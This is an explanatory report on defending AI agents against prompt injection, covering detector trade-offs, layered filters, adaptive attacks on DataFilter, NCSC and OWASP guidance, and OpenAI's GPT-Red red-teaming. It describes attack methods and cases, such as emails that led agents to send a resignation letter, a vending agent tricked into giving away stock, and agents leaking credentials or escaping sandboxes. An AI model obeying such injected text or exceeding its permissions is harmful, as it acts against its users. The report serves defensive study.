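DataFilter is a small language model that deletes injected instructions from a document before the agent's main model reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* describes an early version that was trained without being given the user's request and removed every sentence that looked like an instruction. None of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, but it also deleted harmless instructions that the agent needed, such as the items on a to-do list.

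The cost of a false alarm depends on how many there are for each real attack. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 carry an attack, with a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The numbers are invented but not unfair to the detector. It flags

- 90 of the 100 attacks, and
- 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999.

Of 10,089 flagged documents, about 90 are real attacks, or one in 112. At one minute per document, a person would need 168 hours to review them all, more than four working weeks. Because most of the documents are harmless, the reviewer will be strongly tempted to approve everything quickly, which could let the 90 attacks through. If the company blocks whatever the detector flags, it loses 9,999 harmless documents that employees may have needed.

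For half of the flagged documents to be real attacks, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000, without catching fewer attacks. Current models are far from that. Of the leading models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rates, but it still wrongly flagged 4.03% of harmless HTML pages. Its accuracy implies it caught about 80% of the attacks. At those rates, the company would get roughly 40,300 false alarms and 80 real ones.

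### Whether layers multiply

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that also misses 10% seems to leave only 1%. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

The second factor is 10% only if the two filters fail independently. If B misses half of the attacks that get past A, together they miss 5%. If B misses exactly the same attacks as A, together they miss 10%, the same as A alone.

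Even if two filters are perfectly independent, the operator has to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the company's 1,000,000 documents.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 |
| Two filters, flag if either one objects | 99 | 19,898 |
| Two filters, flag only if both object | 81 | 100 |

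The strictest arrangement catches nearly every attack but doubles the false alarms. The most lenient one almost eliminates false alarms but misses 19 attacks, compared with 10 for a single filter.

Real filters are not fully independent. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small language models trained on mixtures of harmless text and known attacks, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. Chen and colleagues ran a test that lets us measure the overlap for a single model. They gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, every attacked page as HTML, as plain formatted text and as the simplified outline that browsers make for screen readers. Its accuracy implies that it missed about 26%, 38% and 26% of attacks in the three formats. If these failures were independent, it would have missed only 2.6% of attacks in all three formats, but it missed 12.3%, almost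 five times as many. Flagging a page whenever any format looked suspicious would also have stopped at least 35% of harmless pages, because the model wrongly flagged that many from the outline alone.

One model reading the same page three times is an unfavourable case for layering. A detector and a well-trained main model from different companies might complement each other better, and results from Nasr and colleagues allow a rough check. Their search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario with no defence and in 71% with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it succeeded in 75%. If PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini's own resistance were independent, the search should have beaten the two together in about 53% of scenarios (0.71 × 0.75), and it did so in 49%. The same calculation predicts 68% for Model Armor and 71% for PromptGuard, where the actual rates were 56% and 75%. These differences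 may be chance, since there were only 80 scenarios with one run each. Combining different kinds of protection can apparently lower an adaptive attacker's odds about as much as independence would predict, but even the best of these three combinations failed in about half the scenarios.

The hopeful estimate of 1% is wrong mainly because the two 10% rates behind it come from attacks written before the test, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for text that both filters miss. If 1% of the attacker's candidate texts get past both filters, the formula for repeated tries gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates gets through, and the search had a budget of 800. The second filter still makes the attacker work harder, since a single filter would let through about one candidate in ten. That helps if each try costs money or might alert somebody, but much less if the attacker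 can practise in private on a copy of the filters.

Different models also share weak points. Chen and colleagues revised their attacks separately for each of seven models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant, succeeded in about 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and in 284 of those, attacks on the other six models succeeded too. If the failures were independent, all seven models would have failed together in only about 127 tasks. The successful payloads could differ between models, so this doesn't show that a single text works against all of them. It does suggest that some tasks are easier to attack whatever the model, and an operator who uses a second model to check the first should expect it to be vulnerable in many of the same tasks.

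### Ordinary attackers and a filter that rewrites text

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their figures support this for some products. PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%, but PromptGuard only reduced it to 26%. A detector's benefit also depends on the model it protects, since the fixed attack already failed on GPT-5 Mini without any detector.

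DataFilter is meant to remove injected instructions without blocking whole documents. Its final version reads the user's request along with the document, so it can keep instructions that belong to the task and delete the rest. The developers trained it on three simple types of injection. Across three public tests, it lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and reduced the agent's usefulness by about one percentage point.

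The developers then wrote adaptive attacks aimed at DataFilter's own instructions. None succeeded on AgentDojo, where the same attacks had succeeded in 15.7% of cases without the filter. Sitawarin, who had run the evolutionary search for Nasr and colleagues, then used it against DataFilter, and the success rate rose to 83%. The other defences compared in that test did worse, with attack success rates of 93% to 99%, but the developers acknowledge that their filter can't withstand such attacks.

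The 0% and 83% results both came from attacks designed with DataFilter in mind, so tests described as "adaptive" can differ greatly in strength. For AgentDojo, the developers modified one of its existing attack templates, while the search kept revising its texts after every failure. Someone choosing a defence needs to know how hard the attackers tried to break it and whether they had any reason to want it to hold.

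### A smaller gap on small models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptation made less difference. The paper tested seven of the same defences on two small open models and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other model it rose by 11.5 percentage points, so the average rise across the two models was 15.8 points.

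The smaller gap is weak evidence that the defences are stronger than they seemed. The evolutionary search by He and colleagues used settings based on those of Nasr and colleagues, but it succeeded in only 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-4B finished only 61.9% of ordinary tasks, and a small model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons that it fails at the user's. The choice of cases should have widened the gap, since He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on just 40, picked because they were vulnerable.

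He and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures that fits both sets of results. The defences they tested all judge whether outside text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can keep changing it until the defence no longer flags it. The attacker cannot change the user's request, so the researchers train a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from that request.

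In their first attempt to train on a wider range of attacks, He and colleagues added injections generated by an attacking model to the training data. The attacking model had found two formulas that worked and kept producing variations on them, so the defended model learned to resist those two. The success rate of a type of attack missing from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their finished method also rewards the attacking model for using strategies it has not used before.

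With both changes, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the averages for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. The developers took these measurements themselves. DataFilter also did very well in its developers' tests but fared worse when someone else attacked it with a search program, so the new method needs the same kind of independent test before anyone relies on the figures.

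### Weak optimisation attacks on a stronger model

Automated attacks have limits too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient attack with a search guided by a language model. Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with no defence beyond the model's own training. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient attack's payloads succeeded 24.1% of the time and the guided search's 45.2%. When the researchers replaced the gradient calculation with random choices in part of the test, the attack did about as well, so the gradients had contributed little.

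A gradient attack also needs the model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker would have to prepare payloads on an open model and hope they work on the private one. Payloads prepared on Qwen3-4B worked fairly often on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate on a model from another company was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

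These results show that a defence can pass a gradient test and still fail against other attacks. *PIArena* reports that DataFilter and Data Sentinel are highly robust to the same type of gradient attack. But the evolutionary search succeeded against DataFilter in 83% of scenarios, and reinforcement learning defeated Data Sentinel.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack with the guided search than Qwen3-4B, and payloads succeeded against it less than 5% of the time on average. Hofer and colleagues then ran four separate searches for payloads that would work across many tasks. In 30% of the combinations, at least one of the resulting payloads succeeded, so the low average again understated how many tasks were vulnerable. None of these payloads worked on travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search.

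GPT-5's resistance may not last, because an attack's success also depends on which model writes the payloads. The same kind of search succeeded against GPT-5 0.4% of the time when the smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote them and 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 did. Developers who release a more capable model may therefore also be giving attackers a better tool for writing payloads, although safety training made the attacking models refuse some of the work.

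GPT-5 mostly ignored text that openly claimed authority or told it to abandon the user's task, which is also the easiest kind for detectors to recognise. It often asked the user a question before acting, and this alone stopped many attacks. The payloads that succeeded looked like documents the task would normally involve. In one case, the user had asked the agent to deal with a bill that contained the attacker's payment details. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and asked for confirmation, but it still included the attacker's details in its plan for the payment.

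## The UK cyber security centre's advice to reduce likelihood and impact

Even the best of these defences let some attacks through, so anyone who deploys a language model has to decide how much risk to accept. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on that decision on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that prompt injection may well never be completely fixed, and advised organisations to make attacks less likely to succeed and to limit the harm when one does. He began with SQL injection, an older attack that does have a fix.

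### Why SQL injection has a cure

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the customer's surname. A careless programmer might have the site paste whatever the visitor types into a command and send the result to the database as one piece of text. If a visitor types punctuation that closes the surname, followed by a command, the database executes what they typed as part of the instruction. David C notes that a single input box can let an attacker copy or change an entire database this way.

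With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes what the command does before it handles the text, so it can only compare the text with the surnames it holds. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for it as a surname and finds no match. This defence works without anyone having to recognise the attack or predict its wording.

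The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Programming tools then got safer defaults, and SQL injection is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. The comparison may even be too optimistic, because prompt injection has no known fix like the one those website owners could adopt.

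### A deputy that outsiders can confuse

A language model has no placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions. David C sees detectors, special training and markers around outside text as attempts to impose that separation on a technology that lacks it.

David C shows that nothing guarantees the separation, but not how often it will fail, and a well-trained model might one day fail very rarely. He therefore writes only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo is more definite. ReversingLabs quotes him as saying that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". A company choosing a product today can treat the two positions as the same, because adaptive attackers still succeed often enough to matter.

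David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection and think of the model as a confused deputy. In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Suppose a company's reporting program can write to every folder, including the payroll folder. An employee with no access to the payroll asks the program to save a report under the payroll file's name, and the program overwrites the file.

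Programmers can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions before it saves anything, which works because the program can identify who made the request. An email assistant often can't, and if the model treats a sentence in a stranger's email as the user's request, it will act on that sentence with the user's authority. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

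Software around the model can still keep track of whose text the model has read. David C recommends a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would have had no access to internal files while a stranger's email was in its input, so the EchoLeak email couldn't have made it leak them. But Copilot also couldn't have compared a customer's email with the customer's contract, which is the kind of work companies buy it for. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

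### Four groups of measures

David C sorts his practical advice into awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring.

The centre's advice includes raising awareness because even experienced web developers often don't understand prompt injection, and although many courses on building AI systems cover it, not all do. People responsible for the risk also need to know that no product or appliance will remove it. A manager who believes a filter has solved the problem may approve permissions they would otherwise have refused.

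David C asks developers designing a system to picture an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can use, since the worst that attacker could do is also the worst an injection could do. He wants developers to put more effort into ordinary program code that limits what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. Such code could, for example, enforce permissions that apply regardless of what the model has read.

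Some techniques make an injection less likely to work, such as Microsoft's ways of marking outside text or, more simply, enclosing it in tags, both of which David C gives as examples. How much they help depends on the model, as Nasr and colleagues found with Spotlighting. David C warns against phrase lists. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

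For monitoring, developers need to know what normal use looks like and keep enough records to notice anything else, possibly including all the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. David C expects that an attacker will probably have to "hone their attack", so a run of failed tool calls could reveal one early. But an attacker who subscribes to the same product can practise on their own account, leaving only the finished attack in the victim's records. Someone also has to respond in time, because a company can't take back a file once it has been sent out. In August 2026, after AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

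If a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after these measures, David C writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. A recruiter who reads every CV anyway loses little if a candidate manipulates the model's summary. A finance department that lets a model pay invoices unsupervised could lose a great deal. A conventional program that matches invoices to orders might do the job instead, and it wouldn't treat text on an invoice as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, also recommends that organisations consider such alternatives for repetitive tasks, and suggests dropping processes that have little value.

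### What each half of the advice is worth

A simple formula separates the two aims in David C's advice:

expected loss = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success.

The NCSC gives no such formula, and the figures here are invented for illustration. A company faces 1,000 attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs £10,000. It can buy a better filter, limit the damage, or do both.

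| Measure | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | £10,000 | £500,000 |
| Better filter | 0.5% | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Limit on damage | 5% | £500 | £25,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | £500 | £2,500 |

The filter and the limit save similar amounts until attackers respond. The filter cuts successful attacks from fifty a year to five, but attackers can send 10,000 emails instead of 1,000 at almost no cost, which returns the company's expected loss to £500,000. They can also revise their text until more than 0.5% of attempts succeed. With the limit, neither tactic can make a single success cost the company more than £500, provided that ordinary code enforces the limit and the model can't change it.

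A limit on each payment still leaves a company exposed to repeated attacks. If an assistant can pay out £500 at a time, twenty successful attacks could cost £10,000. A limit of £500 a month would cap the monthly loss, but it would also block legitimate payments once the allowance was spent. Stealing a customer list takes only one success, and an attacker with a 0.5% chance per try would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 independent tries. The company can limit that loss only by denying the model access to all or most of the list.

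The damage is also easier to estimate than the chance of success. A company can review the tools and files its agent can access and work out what an attacker could do with them. The chance of success depends on the attacker, and tests of the same defence have given success rates as far apart as 0% and 83%, so a company that enters the lower figure in the formula will calculate its risk as zero.

Even when the figures are accurate, two organisations with the same expected annual loss can face very different worst cases. Suppose a shop and a small bank each face 1,000 attacks a year, and each has an expected annual loss of £50,000. In a typical year, five attacks on the shop succeed and cost £10,000 apiece. Each attack on the bank has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding but would cost £50 million. The bank would lose nothing in about 999 years out of 1,000, and the loss in the remaining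 year would probably put it out of business. The shop can treat its losses as a running cost, but the bank has to make the £50 million loss impossible, for example by giving the model no way to make payments of that size.

The NCSC's August 2026 advice also starts from the consequences. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk is acceptable. Wherever a failure would exceed the acceptable risk, it should then add safeguards beyond the model's own.

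### Whether stopping 99% of attacks is enough

Many security engineers would reject the filter's half of this calculation. In his newsletter post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He has since said the same of 99%. Web developers hold this standard because they can meet it. If one SQL injection in a hundred got past a parameterised query, they would call that a bug and fix it. Attackers also search for an attack that works rather than choosing one at random, and they can reuse it once they find it.

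However, attacks take resources to mount, and many attackers are opportunists. David C's remark about honing an attack implies effort and some risk of discovery. In tests by Chen and colleagues, injections from real websites rarely worked unless someone adapted them, and nobody got the secret out of Irarrázaval's assistant. For a criminal who works in bulk, a filter can make an attack not worth making. Suppose a campaign costs £2,000 to prepare, reaches 1,000 companies and earns £100 from each success. At a 5% success rate, it brings in £5,000. With a filter that stops 99% of those successes, it brings in about £50, and the criminal would do better to try something else. The filter would then reduce the number of attacks as well as their chance of success.

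That calculation makes the filter look better than it is, because it assumes that an attack's success at one company is independent of its success at another. Companies that buy the same product run much the same filter, so an email that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at most of the others. A filter that stops 99% of attacks on average might stop 99 campaigns completely and let the hundredth through to nearly every company. Criminals therefore have an incentive to find that one before sending anything.

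Willison's objection is decisive against giving an agent access to a company's payroll because a filter stops 99% of attacks, but it is much weaker against adding the same filter to an agent that could do little harm anyway. Willison favours designs in which outside text can't trigger any consequential action, though he regrets that these help only application developers and not end users.

### OWASP's ranking and its incident records

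David C also cited the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks common security risks, on the importance of prompt injection. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in the previous editions, and for the first time OWASP compared its experts' votes with records of real flaws and failures. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

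Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams' work against prompt injection, which leaves "fewer clean exploits" to reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely noticed it. A database might also list an injection that leaked customer records as a disclosure of sensitive information, the risk that OWASP ranks second. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that someone found and reported, so they can't supply the number of attacks that the expected-loss formula needs. Invicti, which sells security software, concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, but the evidence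 doesn't show that.

OWASP's advice is similar to the NCSC's but blunter. David C thinks a complete fix is unlikely, while OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It advises them to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. In a September 2026 OWASP press release, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, called for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Wilson works for a security company, and such companies sponsor the project, so some of its supporters stand to sell those controls.

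The largest change near the top of OWASP's list supports the same approach. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third. OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP also advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden instructions they give a model, and never to rely on those instructions alone to control access. A line in the prompt that forbids an assistant to email strangers doesn't remove its ability to do so, and an attacker can get the model to ignore that line.

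OWASP's new edition also covers injections that an agent saves to its long-term memory or to a document store it consults. Such an injection can influence every later session that uses the same material, so the formula's damage per success can keep growing until somebody finds and deletes the entry.

### Newer advice from the NCSC

The NCSC has since extended its advice from language models in general to agents. In May 2026 it summarised the guidance it had written with its four partner countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC told organisations to start with small pilots on clearly defined tasks, and to give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time possible. The NCSC was also firmer than David C had been in his cautious remark about unsuitable uses, saying that an agent isn't ready for deployment if an organisation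 can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

On 20 August 2026, after the incidents Whitehouse commented on, the NCSC published interim advice that formal guidance will later replace. It responds mainly to agents that exceed their instructions without any attacker's help. The controls also apply to prompt injection, because a limit on what an agent can do holds whether a stranger's email or the agent's own mistake caused the action. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations shouldn't rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, which attackers can bypass. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends running the agent in a sandbox that blocks network connections by default and allows only those the task requires.

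Each agent should also have its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that the organisation can tell which agent did what and a stolen credential soon stops working. The NCSC counts every key and logged-in session an agent holds as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure could damage. It wants a named person responsible for each agent's operation and a way to halt the agent at once.

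The advice warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls that contain them, and so escape from a sandbox. People also make mistakes in these controls, as Microsoft did with Copilot's list of approved sites. These risks apply to any limit on damage, so a company that counts on losing no more than £500 per attack has to test the code that enforces the limit as seriously as the filter.

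## ChatGPT's browser agent and the search for attacks before others find them

The NCSC's advice leaves open how a company could lower an attack's chance of success in a product people already use. For ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI attacked the agent and retrained it on the attacks that worked. The agent could read pages, click and type in the user's browser, including on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down* (2026) reports that the company was moving the browsing agent into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI has also kept its method of attacking and retraining the agent, and has greatly expanded it.

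### The Atlas cycle

OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. Before settling on an injection, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on that text and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of loop, but OpenAI's attacker learned more from each failure.

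OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacks it worries about take many steps. An attempt to make an agent transfer money may succeed or fail only at the end of a long task, and reinforcement learning can handle such late feedback. OpenAI says the attacker steered the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

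OpenAI demonstrated one of these attacks. The attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. Its engineers also study records of those attacks for weaknesses outside the model, and may then change the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input or other safeguards. OpenAI had already sent an agent retrained this way to all Atlas users when it published the post. The updated agent noticed the injection in the resignation email and asked the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

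That is weak evidence of a general improvement, because OpenAI had just trained the agent against this kind of attack. The December post also includes no success rate from before or after the update, so it is unclear whether the new agent resists most attacks or only a few more than the old one. OpenAI published figures seven months later, when it announced a more powerful attacker called GPT-Red.

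### How GPT-Red learns

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI built the attacker. They started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They used self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time.

Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of several target models. The training program picks a place where an outsider could have written text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red is typically given the user's latest message and the text originally there. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times before submitting a final attack, and automatic checks reject any attack that alters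 something a real outsider couldn't reach.

The program then inserts the attack, lets the target continue its task and scores both models. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing the task.

As the targets learn to resist simple attacks, GPT-Red has to find more complex ones. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, much like the attacking model that He and colleagues trained. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training the attacker against many targets with different strengths. Attacks that had beaten one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

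OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios unlike those in its training, using a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. In *GPT-Red* (2026), its post announcing the system, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average, so it probably doesn't mean that the participants together failed in 87% of scenarios. Much of the gap also comes from being able to practise. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target.

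In a harder test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation first. When it attacked the real agent, the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider who could build a good enough simulation might be able to rehearse the same way. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that attackers can't get hold of it.

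### What GPT-5.6 had not seen in training

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct injection, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's headline claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company also says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

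The main danger to a browser agent comes from attacks in web pages and emails, not from direct injections. To test how GPT-5.6 handles such attacks when they differ from those it trained on, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. They also left one collection of tasks from each domain out of training, along with everything that involved coding agents.

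| Indirect injections tested on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate | Kept out of GPT-5.6's training |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed unchanged | 0%, after correcting one marking error | The attacks |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% of attempts | The scenarios |
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, unfamiliar collections of tasks, and coding agents | Between 11% and 50%, depending on the test | The attacks, the collections and all coding tasks |

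The first result comes from a static test of attacks that people wrote for older models, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. The second can't be compared directly with the 84% against GPT-5.1, because it is a share of attempts and the older figure is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed in 64% of scenarios. The true figure is probably lower, since that formula overestimated every measured rate for the Claude models.

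The last row is the most informative, and its result is much worse than 0.05%. Some of those failures may be marking errors, which Wallace and colleagues say make a perfect score impossible in some tests. But GPT-5.6 clearly remained vulnerable to strong attacks that it hadn't trained on. A complete product should do better than the model alone, because OpenAI adds other safeguards.

Outside tests also suggest that the problem is far from solved. On the Gray Swan benchmark of July 2026, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as against Anthropic's Opus 5, even though Sol may well have been OpenAI's most robust model at the time.

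### OpenAI's head start

In December, OpenAI argued that it could stay ahead of outside attackers because it knows how its own defences work, has a great deal of computing power, and can see the model's full reasoning, which it hides from users.

Experiments by Wallace and colleagues support part of this argument. Given the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could learn from each result than when its attempts were independent. But anyone with a ChatGPT account can also study the replies and revise an attack. Outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how much seeing it helps, because the attacker received it together with other feedback. OpenAI's computing power is a clearer advantage, since few outsiders could afford a training run of GPT-Red's size.

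Outsiders have still found attacks that worked on OpenAI's products. On 16 December 2025, six days before the Atlas post, OpenAI fixed a flaw that the security company Radware had discovered. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that a malicious email could make ChatGPT leak data from connected accounts or save the attacker's instructions in its memory. Ye and colleagues also independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning, at around the same time as OpenAI.

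Six months after the Atlas post, another security company, LayerX, used one method to deceive six browser agents and plugins, including Atlas. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX convinced each agent it was playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. All six then sent the researchers a harmless file that stood in for the user's login credentials.

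These cases show that outsiders sometimes find attacks before OpenAI does, but they can't show how often OpenAI finds them first. An attack that OpenAI finds and fixes internally may never become public, while security companies have strong reasons to publicise the attacks they find. OpenAI could make its claim testable by publishing the share of outsiders' reports that describe attacks it already knew about.

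The LayerX attack also points to a limit of automated search, which covers only the situations its designers set up. GPT-Red changes a single tool result or a small set of files, while LayerX led the agents through a puzzle and then to another page. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns, and that people may find kinds of attack it never tries.

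### Attacks that resemble social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information or access. Early attackers could add an instruction to a Wikipedia article and wait for a model to read it. Newer models are less likely to obey a bare instruction, so attackers now supply a believable reason to follow it.

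OpenAI gives the example of an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant already had permission to process employee records. The attack worked 50% of the time in tests with one user request, which asked for thorough research on the day's emails about new employees.

A filter would have to establish whether the meeting took place and whether anyone had given that permission to catch such an email. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. OpenAI gives no figures, but the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against similar messages. A filter could do better with access to the company's calendar and staff directory,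 though it still couldn't check some claims. Training the agent's own model has the same limit, since even a careful reader can't tell from an email alone whether a manager approved a payment.

OpenAI therefore recommends treating an agent like a customer service employee. An employee who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a customer who lies about a missing payment. A sensible company trains its staff to spot such lies, but it also uses software to cap how much each employee can refund, which limits the loss when a lie succeeds.

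### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where an agent needs such limits. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker who wants to steal data needs both. An injection in a stranger's email can distort the agent's answer, but it can't leak the user's files if the agent can't send anything out. An outsider also has no way to influence an agent that reads only text its user wrote, even if that agent can send messages.

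Most useful agents have both sources and sinks, so developers have to look for paths that connect them. Each path is a high-risk flow, and a check at the sink can stop an attack there even if nobody noticed the injection at the source.

Opening a web address sends that address to the site's owner, so an attacker can try to make an agent open an address with private data written into it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, a weakness similar to the one that let data out of Microsoft's Copilot. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

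OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address appears in an index of public web pages, compiled without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. The check guards only against data leaking through the address, so a page that passes can still contain false information or another injection.

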